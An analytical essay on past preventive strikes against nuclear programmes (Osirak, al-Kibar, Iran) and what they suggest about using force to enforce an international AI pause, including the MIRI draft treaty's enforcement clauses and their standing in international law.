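On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli fighter-bombers destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun to operate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel had never joined. Israel said it had acted in self-defence.

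The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned Israel's attack on Iraq as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council adopted it 15 to 0, with the United States in favour. The resolution noted that inspectors had found Iraq in compliance, called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system, and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council imposed no penalty, but the IAEA suspended its assistance to Israel, according to the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27*. The Council had good reason to worry about inspections, because a government that expects an attack whether or not it admits inspectors has less reason to admit them.

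In *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter (2005) argues that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor did little to delay Saddam Hussein's pursuit of nuclear weapons, though many politicians have credited it with keeping them out of his hands. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make ranged from about 1 to 8 kilograms a year, and even an advanced bomb needs about 5. Diverting enough material for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods some 1,200 times without alerting the French technicians who worked at the site continuously. If they had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

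After the raid, Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and a budget of $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

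Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Before the attack, Iraqi efforts were, in her words, "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Ten years after it, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

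Jeremy Tamsett defends the raid by arguing that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and that Iraq never mastered enrichment. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 with or without the raid, because its scientists had not yet solved the problems of building the weapon itself.

The dispute is about what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. In 1975 he publicly called its purchase a step towards an Arab atomic weapon, so he might eventually have started a secret programme. But the inspected reactor was a poor way to get a bomb, and the raid gave him a reason to look for another way and cover for doing so. The evidence suggests the raid gained Israel little time, if any.

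### Disarming Iraq

Iraq's secret nuclear programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. American aircraft bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites in 1991. But Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many bombs missed, and that some sites escaped because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Inspectors found much of what the bombers had missed.

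Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors could go almost anywhere. Over the next seven years they dismantled the nuclear programme and supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. They could do this because Iraq had lost a war, was under severe sanctions and feared further attacks.

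Limited strikes had mixed results. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and Fuhrmann judges that this significantly set back one of Iraq's methods of enrichment. In December 1998, after Iraq obstructed inspectors again, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Fuhrmann finds that only one of the targets mattered to the nuclear programme. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

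Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, as American forces gathered nearby. The inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and asked for several more months. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, arguing that Iraq's breaches had revived the UN Security Council's 1990 authorisation of force. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The war and its aftermath had killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 American troops by the end of 2011.

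Iraq had met most of its obligations without convincing its enemies that it had. This was a false alarm, as the term is used in the earlier calculations. If a government that stood to gain 100 by cheating and lose 400 if punished thought it had a 25 percent chance of being punished even when it complied, the detection probability needed to deter it would rise from 20 to 40 percent.

### Syria's reactor and its chemical weapons

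In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Fuhrmann reports that few leaders condemned Israel.

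This strike can more plausibly be called enforcement of the NPT than the one on Osirak, because Syria was obliged to declare the reactor. But Israel had not asked the IAEA to inspect the site, and Syria bulldozed it after the strike. Inspectors did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria is not known to have tried to build another. The strike is the clearest success on the list at stopping a single project, and it depended on Israel finding the one building that mattered before the reactor started up.

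In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes. The threat of force removed more chemical weapons than any air strike could have, because the weapons were spread across many sites.

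Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase from which it said the attack had come. A year later, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites. The Security Council had authorised neither strike, and Russia was vetoing resolutions against Syria. Britain defended its part in the second strike as humanitarian intervention.

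The strikes killed few people and did not escalate into a wider war. They may have discouraged further use of sarin, since investigators have confirmed no large sarin attack after 2017. But the first strike did not prevent the attack on Douma, and the United States accused Syria of using chlorine again in 2019.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Neither country had asked the Security Council for authorisation. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed about a thousand people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. American officials said the strikes had set Iran's programme back around two years, while a leaked early assessment by US military intelligence put the delay at a few months.

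Before the strikes, inspectors knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to bomb grade. The IAEA estimates that this could be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. By November 2025 the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's stocks at the sites affected by the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran suspended cooperation after the war but later let inspectors into some undamaged facilities.

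The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and began a war that had killed at least 8,000 people by November, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have not entered any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported.

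Iran now treats the attacks as a reason to keep inspectors out. Its deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that they could not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He also suggested that the agency wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. Three days later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran had provided no information on its declared nuclear material and facilities since June 2025, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

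The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced shortly before the 2025 war. Inspectors have never seen it and don't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the country had built its underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Reiter also thinks Iran learned from Osirak to disperse and hide its facilities.

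The strikes have delayed Iran, at least at the known sites. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facility. This points more to a long delay than to one of a few months. It is weaker evidence that Iran has stopped, because the agency might not detect a small new plant elsewhere.

Force can therefore both lengthen breakout time and slow detection. If strikes add 24 months to the time Iran needs for a bomb but the loss of inspectors delays detection by 12, other governments gain 12 months to respond. If the strikes add only three months, they lose nine. Nobody outside Iran can say which is closer to the truth, mainly because the inspectors have gone.

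### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Using statistical analysis, they find that this is more likely when the two countries have fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverge, or when the target is highly autocratic. They find little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

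Some individual cases do not fit that last finding well. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Fuhrmann reports that officials held back partly because they feared international condemnation. He also writes that the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the likely military costs. Such fears may not stop governments from planning attacks, but they may still strongly influence whether governments carry them out.

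Most attacks on nuclear facilities have come during wars that had other causes. Fuhrmann and Kreps's summary of their research, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, at Osirak and al-Kibar. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. Their forecast failed when Israel attacked in 2025, but the theory behind it held up fairly well, since the two countries had fired missiles at each other's territory the year before.

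The same article explains why strikes on Iraq and Syria could destroy so much. Both countries had concentrated their work at one site and depended on foreign suppliers, who might refuse to help again, as France did when it declined to rebuild Osirak. Iran had many sites, possibly including secret ones, and the expertise to rebuild them. Braut-Hegghammer likewise argued in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that a strike might persuade a state with an early-stage nuclear program to give it up, but could speed up the program of a state that had already mastered enrichment. She recommended pairing any attack with measures to address the target's security fears.

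### The programmes nobody attacked

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. No state bombed any of their facilities before they had a weapon. By contrast, Iraq, Syria and Iran have all suffered attacks on their nuclear facilities, and none of them is known to have built a bomb. (Nor did Nazi Germany, whose supply of heavy water the Allies attacked in Norway.)

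This evidence for force is weaker than it looks, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose there are 20 nuclear programmes, ten weak ones with a 10 percent chance of producing a nuclear weapon and ten strong ones with a 90 percent chance. Other states bomb four of the weak programmes, and the bombing has no effect. We would expect 10 percent of the bombed programmes to succeed, compared with 60 percent of the rest, so anyone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that bombing works very well.

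Selection effects can also make force look less effective than it is, much as Miller argued about sanctions. States tend to attack after diplomacy and sanctions have failed, so the governments they attack are usually the most determined ones.

The decisions not to attack are more informative for an AI pause. President Kennedy considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them, but the United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1994 American officials considered striking North Korea's reactor. Defense Secretary William Perry later said they had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme, but the United States and North Korea agreed on the plutonium freeze instead.

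North Korea had no nuclear weapon at the time, as far as anyone knows, but its artillery could reach Seoul. A government may not need a nuclear weapon to deter an attack if it can do enough damage by other means. China and the United States now have nuclear weapons as well as other means of doing that much damage.

### Treaties that held without force

Several demanding treaties worked without military enforcement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, some 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, and no foreign army forced it to. The Montreal Protocol and the Antarctic Treaty have not needed military enforcement either.

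Unstated threats of force may still have affected some of these agreements. This is hard to test, because a threat that works leaves no attack to record, and an unstated one may leave no documents either. But the influence of such threats should be easier to judge in two kinds of case.

Some treaties are between countries that could not realistically attack each other. The United States could not have bombed Soviet missile bases to enforce a treaty without risking nuclear war, so fear of an enforcement strike cannot explain why the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it had agreed to give up. Moscow had other reasons to comply, including its wish to have American missiles removed from Europe. Military power mattered in these negotiations because each side could offer to give up some of its weapons.

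Some weak states have complied after an open threat of force. Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons in 2013 while American ships were preparing to attack, and Iraq let inspectors return in 2002 when an invasion seemed close. Libya is a less clear case. It began secret talks about its weapons programmes with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, and agreed to give them up in December. But it had been trying for years to escape sanctions, and historians disagree about how much the war affected its decision.

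These examples suggest that threats can work on governments that believe them and expect to be safe if they comply. But in 2011, during an uprising, NATO aircraft bombed the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, who had surrendered his weapons programmes eight years earlier, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government has cited his fate and Saddam's as reasons to keep its nuclear weapons. Whatever the case for intervening in Libya, the bombing made it harder to persuade other governments that disarmament would protect them.

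An unspoken threat of force probably helps keep some small states in the NPT, especially those with few friends and a single vulnerable nuclear site. It is probably a much weaker reason for most members' compliance, since many, such as Sweden and Japan, have never faced a plausible threat of attack over their nuclear programmes. It has the least influence over nuclear powers. No state has ever attacked a nuclear-armed country to enforce a treaty, so there is no precedent for using force to make a country like the United States or China keep one.

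## Force in the proposals for an AI pause

The best-known call to enforce an AI pause by military means is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine in March 2023. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was responding to an open letter that had asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He asked governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve, with no exceptions for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

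He returned to the subject in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he complains that opponents have quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he never used, and that some have falsely claimed he proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that states should protect an existing ban with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He regards the taboo on using nuclear weapons first as one of the great achievements since 1945 and sees no reason to break it.

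### Predictable and avoidable force

Yudkowsky accepts that every law ultimately rests on force. Somebody who refuses to pay tax, then refuses to pay the fine, and then tries to escape from prison may eventually be shot. But in a well-run state, lawful force comes from a few known sources, follows rules that people can learn, and is not used against anyone who obeys them. The laws may still be unjust, but most people see a real difference between a tax collector and a bandit. He wants an AI ban to work the same way, so that a government that builds no unmonitored data centre need not fear the use of force.

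He thinks the ban has to be a treaty because ASI could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban in one country would protect nobody. If a product threatens only customers who understand the risk, he would leave the decision to them. If it threatens bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he thinks cities or countries can make their own rules.

Yudkowsky thinks that violence by individuals could not stop AI for the same reason. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company, its owners would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay the deaths he expects from ASI without preventing any of them. He considers such violence plainly wrong, but he also argues that it is futile, to answer people who suppose that a desperate enough cause must justify it. He compares it to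 killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate someone was. Attacks also make the public and politicians less sympathetic to a movement.

One reader commented below the essay that the predictability of force does not depend only on whether a state uses it. Governments that often make exceptions to their own rules can be as capricious as any vigilante. Under a pause treaty, even a state that thinks it is complying would find it hard to predict a strike that a single government orders on the basis of secret intelligence.

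Yudkowsky would announce the rules as plainly as possible. In his example, North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds a secret data centre. He says diplomats should tell its government that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but would accept the risk. Vague threats are more dangerous, he argues, because wars often start when a leader fails to see that an action will bring a military response. He mentions one view of the Second World War, that Hitler mistook polite British diplomatic language for weakness.

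The example gives his argument limited support, because a clear threat deters only if the government that makes it has a reputation for carrying out its threats. Britain's public guarantee of Poland's independence in March 1939 was fairly clear. Hitler had more reason to doubt that Britain would act on it, since Britain had accepted his march into the Rhineland and the break-up of Czechoslovakia.

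### The risk of nuclear war

The most controversial passage of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* concerns nuclear-armed opponents. Yudkowsky wanted governments to declare that preventing extinction by AI matters more to them than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk of large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposals were likely to cause.

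A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people and ASI would kill all 8 billion, and that a strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping a suspected project for good. If the project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the strike saves an expected 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 400 million lives. By this measure, it is worthwhile only if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below 40 percent. The last column assumes that the intelligence is correct only one time in four and that the wrongly suspected sites are harmless.

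| Chance that the suspected project kills everyone | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war, if the intelligence is certain | The same, if it is right one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Someone who is nearly certain that ASI would kill everyone could still leave a small secret data centre out of the first row, because the site would probably never produce ASI. If the site had a 1 percent chance of producing it, the second row would apply. The calculation leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and counting them would make a higher risk acceptable. It also leaves out other ways of stopping the project, and considering those would make a lower risk appropriate. So a person could share Yudkowsky's view of ASI and still oppose most of the strikes that a ban might call for.

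The threat could also deter the project, making the strikes unnecessary. But a nuclear-armed government will believe the threat only if it thinks the other states would run the risk.

### States that never agreed

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that the plan went well beyond a treaty "with teeth", because it involved attacking any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, does not bind states that never joined.

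Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most treaties bind only their signatories, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike outsiders. He thought this was necessary because a plan that needed every country to agree voluntarily could never work. He cited Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a precedent, but it is a poor one because the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme.

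### How Articles XI and XII would work

The MIRI agreement puts the idea of predictable force into treaty clauses. Scher and colleagues note that they could have left the threat of force implicit, as is common in similar agreements. They state it explicitly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and because a written rule can limit abuse.

Under Article XI of the draft, a party that suspects another of a breach notifies that party and the Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection. If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the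 state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure and military action.

Under Article XII, a party may take Protective Actions when it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards ASI in violation of the agreement, or is about to start. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and parties should use them only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or use military force to disable the hardware and facilities that directly support it.

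The attacking state must also limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves it considerable discretion. It may not use the operation to gain territory, change a government or take resources. When it attacks, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of the operation's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decides that the danger has passed.

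Other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. As written, the promise also binds the party under attack. The council reviews every action afterwards, and if it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can impose the same penalties as for any other breach.

### One state's decision

The draft's most important choice is to let a single party act alone. Article XI lets the council recommend Protective Actions, but under Article XII a party may attack without waiting for that recommendation, or even for a finding that anyone has broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. They add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true, but the draft goes beyond tolerating such a decision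 by making the other parties promise not to respond.

The trigger is also wider than the talk of rogue superintelligence suggests. Under the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, the parties assume that unauthorised training beyond the limits aims at ASI. A company that trained a translation model on 64 H100s for a little over a year could pass 10^24 FLOP and so, on paper, expose itself to military action, although force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Breaches of the research ban are triggers too, but the measures listed in Article XII all target projects, chips and buildings. The website suggests extending the law on crimes against humanity so that governments could prosecute researchers who deliberately try to build ASI.

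Review after an attack is a weak safeguard against mistakes because it cannot undo a strike on a harmless building. The two-member council in the November 2025 version approves inspections and amendments by consensus. If it reviewed attacks the same way, it also could not censure the United States or China without that country's agreement. In the website version, eight votes on the 15-member council could condemn an American or Chinese strike.

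Drafters could reduce this danger by requiring an attacker to request a challenge inspection first. If the target refused to admit inspectors within the required 24 hours, its refusal would be public evidence against it. The request would add little delay in most cases, since a training run big enough to justify an attack would usually take weeks. In the two-member version, a suspect that sat on the council could block the inspection, so the rule would have to let a single member trigger one.

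States that leave the agreement can still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Those sanctions are a precedent for putting pressure on a state that has withdrawn, but the Security Council imposed them, and they did not authorise force.

They also mention ways to make withdrawal harder, which would reduce the need for airstrikes. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or parties could place important data centres in third countries that would confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner withdrew. Hosting abroad also has a legal advantage, because a government that seizes chips on its own territory is not attacking another country. As with chip licences, a government would have to trust foreigners not to disable or seize its chips over an unrelated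 dispute.

### Self-defence against a computation

The website's drafters write that they are not well versed in international law and expect specialists to revise the text. The clause on force, Article XII, would need the most work. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise an exception, and Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII invokes Article 51 and adds that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act pre-emptively.

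Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The builders may intend no harm, and most of them would be surprised if their system escaped control and killed people. Lawyers who accept self-defence against an attack that has not yet begun still require that attack to be imminent.

The test for using force in self-defence before an attack usually comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the steamer, which was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Force must also be proportionate to the need. Pre-emptive force against an enemy about to strike can meet this standard, but preventive force against a danger that is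 still developing does not. Most attacks under Article XII would be preventive.

The draft's procedure makes the test harder to pass. A government that has spent five days waiting for an explanation and weeks trying sanctions has had time to deliberate, but one that skips those steps because of an emergency will have less evidence that the emergency is real.

Some governments and lawyers now read imminence more broadly and ask whether a state would get another chance to stop the attack. This reading suits a pause treaty better, because a state might have to stop a training run before it produced a system that nobody could control. But governments would need to know that this particular run was dangerous, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a cautious limit, but it doesn't show that disaster is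 imminent whenever somebody crosses it. Any other state could also use the broad reading, as Russia could against a Ukrainian laboratory or China against a Taiwanese chip factory.

Another defence in international law, necessity, fits the danger better. A state can plead necessity when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, even if nobody is attacking the state. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its territorial waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No government protested, and a 1969 treaty gave coastal states a right to intervene in such cases.

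An uncontrolled ASI would be a hazard, like a spilling tanker, rather than an enemy army. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck on the high seas, while a data centre stands on another state's territory and often has people in it. States also cannot plead necessity to excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no state may depart from it, and many lawyers consider the ban on force to be such a norm.

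Not every cyberattack counts as force. Governments and lawyers mostly look at the effects. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly created by the United States and Israel that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Physical destruction on that scale probably counts as force. Secretly corrupting a training run so that the model comes out useless might not, though it could still violate the target's sovereignty. States would therefore have a legal reason to prefer covert sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement of a public statement. An attacker could delay the statement for years by saying that security did not yet permit it.

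### Consent and its limits

A treaty can strengthen the case for force against its own parties, because a state may consent to foreign troops on its territory. It is unclear whether a state can consent years in advance to an attack that it opposes at the time. A few treaties have included something like advance consent. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution, and each reserved the right to act alone if they could not act together, but only to restore the arrangements that the treaty had created.

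In July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Greece, Turkey invoked this right and invaded Cyprus. The coup's leaders fell within days, but Turkish troops still hold the north of the island. Cyprus has long argued that no treaty could permit an invasion that violates the UN Charter. Article XII resembles the Cyprus clause, since it also lets one state decide alone and limits the purpose of its action. Its ban on permanent occupation is an improvement, but it relies on the occupying state to withdraw its own troops.

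Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice pointed to the widespread view that the ban on force is such a norm. Lawyers disagree about whether the norm covers every unlawful use of force or only serious aggression. If it covers every unlawful use, a clause allowing attacks on an unwilling party could make the whole treaty void, because the convention does not let states remove the clause and keep the rest. The limits on training and chips could then be void along with Article XII.

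Drafters could avoid this risk by putting the provisions on force in a separate treaty. The website's drafters already expect different treaties to cover different parts of their plan. If a court struck down an agreement on Protective Actions, the chip registers and inspections would then be unaffected. It is less clear whether the promise not to retaliate could be valid in any treaty. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under other treaties, and Article 51 calls self-defence an inherent right.

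The treaty itself gives no legal basis for using force against non-parties. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. A non-party that trained a large model would therefore not be in breach, and if others bombed its data centre, it could claim self-defence and ask allies for help. The law is less clear for a state that has withdrawn. Treaties can impose duties that outlast membership, and the state would have accepted the clause allowing force against it after withdrawal. But a court might doubt that consent to force can continue after a government has clearly revoked it.

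The Security Council could fill much of this gap. It can declare a situation a threat to the peace, impose obligations on every UN member, and authorise force. It has already made general rules that bind states outside a treaty. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, though it did not authorise force. If the United States and China led a pause, they would need nine of the 15 votes to pass a resolution, and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

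| Target of the force | Consent under the MIRI agreement | Could the Security Council authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| A party without a veto | Given in advance, possibly invalid | Yes |
| A state that has withdrawn | Given in advance, then taken back | Yes, unless it has a veto |
| A state that never joined | None | Yes, unless it has a veto |
| The United States, China or another permanent member | Given in advance if it joined | Only if it does not veto the resolution |

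Article XII lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps to try before force. But under the Charter, the Council's approval would in most cases decide whether an attack was lawful. The parties to a pause treaty could ask the Council to endorse the treaty's limits at the start, when the great powers agree, instead of during a crisis.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Some writers expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects even without an international agreement on AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction". According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they predict that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops ASI alone, and will therefore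 launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

The argument applies whether or not the rival can control its ASI. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that data centres are so easy to sabotage that the leading AI powers are already in this position. Nobody has publicly identified a case of one power sabotaging another's frontier training, although American companies have been ahead throughout. Successful sabotage might have stayed secret, but it is at least as likely that governments do not yet believe ASI is close, or do not think sabotage is worth the risk of a conflict.

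A treaty and this kind of deterrence could both lead to an airstrike, but under very different conditions. Under the MIRI agreement, states know that they may not exceed 10^24 FLOP, inspectors can check compliance, and a state that attacks must explain why. Without a treaty, a government can only guess which project its rivals would regard as a bid for dominance, and it has not promised to accept an attack. Deterrence without a treaty also does not require anyone to pause, so both sides can keep training better models as long as neither gets far enough ahead to frighten the other.

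The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could gain by attacking because the other could still retaliate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the AI version "hyperactive", with a constant danger of pre-emptive attack. A nuclear power could wait until it was attacked, but a government worried about ASI has to act before its rival builds it. If the government thinks there is a 5 percent chance each month that its rival will do so unnoticed, the chance over a year is 46 percent. This gives the government a strong reason to strike early, when the evidence is weakest, and gives the rival a matching reason to hide its work or strike first.

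American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks as a policy option. *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security published on 27 August 2026, considers how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's author, the former White House official Jacob Stokes, discusses cyberattacks, physical sabotage, and missiles and bombs as ways for a state that has fallen behind to stop the leader. The passages TechRadar quotes put bombing last and describe it as the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation, although the headline presents the report as advice to bomb China.

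The executive summary on CNAS's site does not mention strikes. It recommends that Washington rehearse how and when it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI, open diplomatic channels to Beijing, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Two of its other points weaken the case for an attack. It predicts that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. It also warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct event that others can observe, in which case nobody would know when to intervene.

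China's state-run press treated the report as a threat. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* said talk of attacking civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also asked where such reasoning would stop, since a government could call any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The newspaper has an interest in portraying Washington as reckless, but the question is fair and applies equally to a Chinese attack on American data centres. A treaty with agreed limits would at least answer it.

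In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and TechRadar reports that this knocked some American military systems offline. Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs military software alongside services for banks and hospitals might qualify, though the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians. These rules apply once fighting has begun and do not permit a state to start it. A data centre used only to train a forbidden model might not be a lawful target even during a war.

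The countries involved were already at war, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a peacetime strike on a data centre would start one, but they suggest how it could. Armed forces now rent computing power from the same companies that serve the public, so a government whose data centre is struck may not know whether the attacker wanted to stop a training run or to disable its army's computing before a larger attack. The public statement that Article XII requires might reassure the government if it came immediately and the government believed it.

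## Whether a pause needs enforcement clauses

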